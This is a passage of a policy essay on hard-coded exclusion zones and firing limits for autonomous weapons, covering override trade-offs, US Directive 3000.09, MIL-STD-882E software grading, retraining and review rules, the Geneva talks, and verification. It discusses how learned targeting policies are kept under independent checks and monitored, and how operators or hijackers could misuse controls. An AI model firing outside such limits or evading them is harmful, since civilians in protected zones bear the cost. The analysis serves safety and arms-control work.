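The same goes for someone who takes over the controls. Yu and Scheidegger list spoofed commands among the causes of geofence violations, along with driver distraction and software faults. An attacker who gains the operator's access can do whatever the operator can. If the operator can't override the limit, the attacker may still use the weapon against targets outside the zones, but can't fire into them through its ordinary controls.

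Honest mistakes may matter most, because they need no enemy. Let $p$ be the chance per mission that a crew uses an override rightly and $q$ the chance that it uses one wrongly. If a right use prevents harm $B$ and a wrong use causes harm $H$, the override does more good than harm only if

$$pB > qH.$$

Suppose that in 10,000 missions a crew would use the override correctly twice and wrongly ten times. For the override to save lives overall, each correct use would have to save more than five times as many people as each wrong use kills. If each wrong use killed 30 people, the lowest death count for Kunduz, each correct use would have to save more than 150, and few cases of self-defence involve that many lives.

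The result depends on the invented figures. If a second person has to approve each use and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, one wrong use remains against two right ones, and the override looks worthwhile. To catch that many, the second person needs independent information and enough time to use it. The *Saratoga*'s missile operator asked a colleague who had no such information, and at Kunduz the headquarters had it but didn't use it in time.

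Flight 72 is the best evidence for trusting people with an override. The ATSB called the crew's responses timely and appropriate. The captain noticed that his display was unreliable and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. A remote operator often has only the camera picture and position that the weapon sends, and nothing to check them against, so the case for an override is weaker than in a cockpit.

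### Withholding fire and taking over movement

The computers on flight 72 did harm by moving the aircraft. If the same kind of false spike reached a limit that only withholds fire, the gun would just be unable to fire for a few seconds. A spike in the other direction could make a forbidden shot look safe. Designers can guard against this by letting a single unsafe reading withdraw permission to fire, but requiring independent sensors to agree over several readings before permission is granted. This requirement delays firing.

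A limit on movement, unlike one on firing, has no safe side to err on. If it brakes on a single bad reading, the vehicle may stop in front of a lorry, but if it waits for several readings, the vehicle may already be in the zone. An absolute limit is therefore much easier to defend for firing than for steering.

On a crewed vehicle with a gun, designers can let the driver override the steering limit but give nobody a way to restore release permission inside the zone. A crew under fire could then escape through the grounds of a hospital but could not fire the gun there. A remote operator could have the same authority over an uncrewed vehicle, but a hijacker would also have it and could use the vehicle to ram people.

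The distinction doesn't settle every case. If a missile is 6 km from a ship and approaching at 300 m/s from the direction of a protected zone, the crew has 20 seconds before impact. The crew may die because a limit withheld fire, even though the limit didn't move anything. The designers can narrow the zone as far as the weapon's effects allow, or give the ship decoys that don't need release permission. If neither is enough, they have to choose between protecting the crew and protecting the people in the zone. With an absolute limit, they make that choice before anyone knows how many people are at risk in each place.

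It also fails for a one-way attack drone. Withholding the detonation doesn't stop the drone from falling on somebody, and its designers can't let the operator correct its course without also letting the operator fly it into a hospital. They can allow no steering override and accept that a false position may send the drone to the wrong place, or keep its whole flight far enough from every protected site that nobody needs an override.

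## What weapons policy and safety reviews require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It doesn't require designers to build in a limit that nobody can override. The closest requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

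### An area that the operator can extend

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack vehicles for 40 minutes inside a square 5 km across, and the drone follows a truck to the edge. It may break off. It may also ask the operator, who can tell it to carry on past the edge and into the grounds of a hospital. The law of war may forbid the second outcome, but the area clause allows both. With $A$ for the area and $o$ for the operator's approval, the clause requires

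$$\Box\,\big(\text{engage} \rightarrow (\text{inside } A \,\vee\, o)\big).$$

A hard constraint would be the same formula without $o$.

The clause is still worth having because it prevents a learned policy from extending the area by itself. If the radio link fails, no approval can arrive, so a weapon that complies has to stop. A drone with no link at all, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, would have no other option.

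But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a drone to search for targets across a whole province for a day can satisfy the clause by setting the area to the whole province. The clause also covers only where the weapon may fight, not the places inside that area that it must avoid. Officials who review a design check that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, but they also judge this by what the commander and operator intend.

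A fixed exclusion zone has a different purpose, because it must also stop shots that the commander intends. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its glossary says this means reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not minimizing risk by never engaging. That is reasonable for a whole weapon, since one that never fires is useless, but it makes avoiding unintended engagements a soft constraint.

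The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited only the time frame, and the 2023 version added the area limit. The 2023 version also weakened the requirement for testing and training, which previously had to "ensure" that weapons kept to the limit and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons do. The newer wording more accurately reflects what tests can establish.

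The 2012 text was firmer in one respect. It required that uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, be designed not to start selecting their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 policy omits this requirement. A weapon designed to select its own targets when communications fail would presumably now count as autonomous and need senior approval, rather than being banned.

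### Who checks the area clause

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the first review, they verify that the design meets the area clause.

Many weapons don't need this review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and target objects rather than people. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to function as an autonomous weapon. Two drones with the same hardware could therefore follow different approval routes if their owners describe the intended use differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

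In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the area clause, which is in a different part of the directive, so the weapon would still have to stay within its area. However, the senior officials would not have verified that it can.

An autonomous weapon, by definition, needs no operator once someone has activated it. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise by choosing the area and launching the weapon hours before it strikes. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is accurate only if the commander's earlier decisions count as being in the loop.

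### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The new version had not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation. News coverage up to early December mentions no release, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Nobody outside the government can yet know whether the new version will keep the area clause.

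The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days. It sets no requirements for areas, exclusion zones or limits that bind commanders, and its emphasis on the chain of command makes such limits seem unlikely.

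Under one clause, the government must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. An update like the one that removed DJI's geofences would break this rule if DJI sent it to a military system without approval. A limit that only the manufacturer could unlock would probably break it too. The arrangement described earlier, in which a safety authority also signs every change, seems compatible with the rule because the government would know about the limit and have approved it.

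The memorandum followed a dispute about limits that a company had set by contract. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. An exclusion zone that the government itself specifies doesn't raise the same conflict, but officials who resent company limits may be wary of it too.

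A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect US troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing and verification, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The Pentagon had already approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

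The chapter describes a possible future, and the same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. A shift from starting attacks to monitoring them would still matter for fixed limits. When a person has to start each attack, nothing happens if the operator is slow or distracted, but when the person only monitors, the attack goes ahead and a limit in the weapon may be the only thing left to stop it. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide them.

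### How a safety review grades software

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the US military's method for system safety. Engineers list the hazards, such as "the gun fires into a protected zone", and rate how severe and how likely each one is. Then they reduce the risk, check that the measures work, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. A hazard that could kill somebody counts as "catastrophic". Its risk stays at "medium" or higher, however unlikely the engineers make it, unless they eliminate the hazard, for instance with a physical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the protected zone.

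Software is harder to rate, because nobody can reliably estimate how often unproven code will fail. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has over the hazard and how severe the result could be, from 1 (most critical) to 5 (not related to safety).

| Control that the software has | Catastrophic hazard | Critical hazard (serious injury) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing can intervene in time if it goes wrong | 1 | 1 |
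| Independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
| Something else must complete each command, with redundant independent protection | 2 | 3 |
| It only gives people information for their decisions | 3 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 5 |

The grade determines which analyses and tests engineers must do. Grade 1 requires them to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Grade 2 does not require code analysis, and grade 3 does not require design analysis either. Grade 4 requires only safety tests.

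A learned policy that can fire a gun by itself gets grade 1, so engineers have to analyse its code, but a neural network's code doesn't show where the gun will fire. For small networks, proofs about the weights can partly replace this analysis. For a camera-based policy, engineers can complete the paperwork and still not know where the gun will fire.

If the policy can only request a shot and an independent device has to permit it, the policy may drop to grade 2, which does not require analysis of its code. The software that calculates the permission is then the last protection before the shot, so it gets grade 1. This is a good trade because a zone check is short enough to analyse line by line. A firing cutout with a metal cam needs no software grade.

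The standard gives designers a reason to put a fixed limit outside the policy but doesn't require it. If engineers skip the work for grade 1, they must treat the risk as "high", and a sufficiently senior acquisition official may still accept it. The method also deals with accidents, and an operator who deliberately fires into a protected zone with a working gun hasn't caused one in this sense. Safety reviewers may therefore have no reason to ask whether the weapon should have blocked the shot.

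### When retraining reopens a review

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, the military services may not order another safety review of a weapon for the same use unless a material change has increased the risk. Reviewers must also consider the risk of delay, explain any refusal in a signed statement, and give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk.

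Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes corrections to who handles legal reviews, so the rule on safety reviews apparently stands. The new copy still directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

The rule makes sense for hardware that stays the same. Drones have been flying over US bases, and if the army has already tested a gun, a second review of the same gun by the air force mostly adds delay. But a learned policy may change every few weeks as new drones appear, and Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that developers can reprogram the autonomy algorithms rapidly.

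As reported, the rule leaves "material change" undefined. Suppose developers retrain a counter-drone gun because the enemy's drones have started to fly lower. The gun, its code and its purpose stay the same, so a reviewer who compared the parts lists would find no material change. But the old policy fired only at elevations of 20 degrees or more, so its line of fire passed about 73 m above the ground at a distance of 200 m. The new policy also fires at 5 degrees, where the line passes at 17 m, below the roof of a 30 m hospital.

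The rule is also circular. It requires a new review only if a change creates new risk, but finding out whether a change to a learned policy has created new risk requires testing.

A workable definition of a material change could start from what the earlier review relied on. If it relied on behaviour the policy had learned, such as not firing at low elevations, then every retraining is a material change, because any weight may have shifted. If it relied on a separate limit and assumed the policy could behave as badly as possible, retraining does not affect the main safety argument, but it can change how often the limit has to intervene. If the review assumed at most one intervention per 100 flights, 300 independent test flights without an intervention would support that assumption at 95% confidence. A policy that exceeded the assumed rate would count as materially changed even if the limit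 itself had not changed.

Other US rules apply under different conditions. Since 8 September, developers have needed human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows | Does retraining count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after initial operational testing | Tests that critical safety features still work | Yes |
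| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved | Two new rounds of senior approval | Unclear, since new weights can leave the algorithm's code unchanged |
| Counter-drone memorandum | A material change that creates new risk | Another safety review | Unclear |
| Software instruction | An AI tool writes or changes safety-critical code | A person reviews and approves the change | Probably not, because training changes weights and not code |

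The first row gives the best protection, and the memorandum doesn't appear to cancel it. But the directive lets the Pentagon's test director decide much of what the retesting involves, and a test of "critical safety features" is only straightforward if the weapon has a separate feature to test. If the limit exists only in the weights, testers have to examine the whole learned policy again.

Developers also have to monitor the weapon in service, since the rate of interventions may rise as conditions change. The directive requires this, though projects may not always do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for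 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The office that teaches the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

### The Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed international limits that come closer to a fixed zone than anything in US policy. Since 2021, it has said that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. For all others, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks. It would also restrict their use to places where no civilians are present.

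The US directive bases the area where a weapon may operate on the commander's intent. The Red Cross proposal would set legal limits on the area a commander may choose, so an operator's approval couldn't make an unlawful area lawful. The proposal doesn't specify whether orders or hardware should impose these limits, so a weapon without a built-in zone could comply if its users kept to the rules.

A group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished a draft framework on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets. According to RTVI, they made the changes in about 15 hours on the last day of a closed session, where each had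 about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other countries. The draft also lost its references to "predictable" and "reliable" operation.

Another deletion matters more for built-in limits. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* reports that Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, found that the final text no longer refers to the *design and development* of autonomous weapons. An exclusion zone in a weapon's hardware is a matter of design. The text still recognises that compliance with the law of war requires human judgement and control, and it restricts weapons that nobody can use lawfully. A state could argue that some weapons are lawful only with a built-in zone, but it would have to base that argument on rules about use.

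Neither government gave the Washington Post a reason for the cuts. Both have long said that the existing law of war is sufficient, and on 22 September Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any globalist scheme to control AI. They have a serious argument, because the law of war already forbids attacks on hospitals with any weapon, and detailed design rules might be out of date before states ratify them. But existing law binds people, and a learned policy that misidentifies a hospital can't understand that law or be bound by it.

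The convention's review conference met in November to decide whether the draft should lead to a treaty. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to finish within a year. But all 128 parties have to agree, and Russia objected. The talks collapsed on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. States settled for the two-year mandate to develop, by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Any one party can therefore block a clause on area, duration or design during those two years.

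### Confirming another state's limit

Even if states agreed on built-in limits, each would want to know whether the others had installed them. An outsider could learn little from watching the weapons in use, because a drone that turns away from a hospital may have a built-in exclusion zone or may be following its operator's command.

Inspectors could test a sample. Suppose a state declares that all of its 10,000 drones have the limit, but 5% don't. If inspectors test 59 drones at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one without it. For each test, they would load a practice zone and ask the state's operators to try every control they have to get the drone inside.

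This would show that the commands the operators tried cannot override the limit. Inspectors would need the wiring diagrams to establish that no other path leads to the actuators or the firing circuit, and few armed forces would show those diagrams to a possible enemy. If both sides trusted a neutral laboratory, it might examine the design and report only the result.

Inspection results also go out of date. Rebuilding a missile silo takes months and is visible to satellites, but a technician can change a drone's software indoors in minutes. The seals and checksums described earlier help only if inspectors can return and read the checksums with their own equipment, since the host could display a false value on its own screen. The host, however, will fear that the inspectors' equipment copies more than a checksum.

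The zone list is a separate problem, because even a working limit protects nobody if the list is empty. A state may not want to publish the list, since omissions could reveal what it plans to attack. It could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the list that doesn't disclose the contents. If the weapon later hit a hospital, the state could release the list to investigators, who could check whether it matched the fingerprint and included the hospital. This would provide evidence after a strike but wouldn't prevent one.

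States have argued over a simpler version of this problem. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States physically converted dozens of bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia had the right to inspect them, but in 2018 it still complained that it could not confirm they were incapable of nuclear use.
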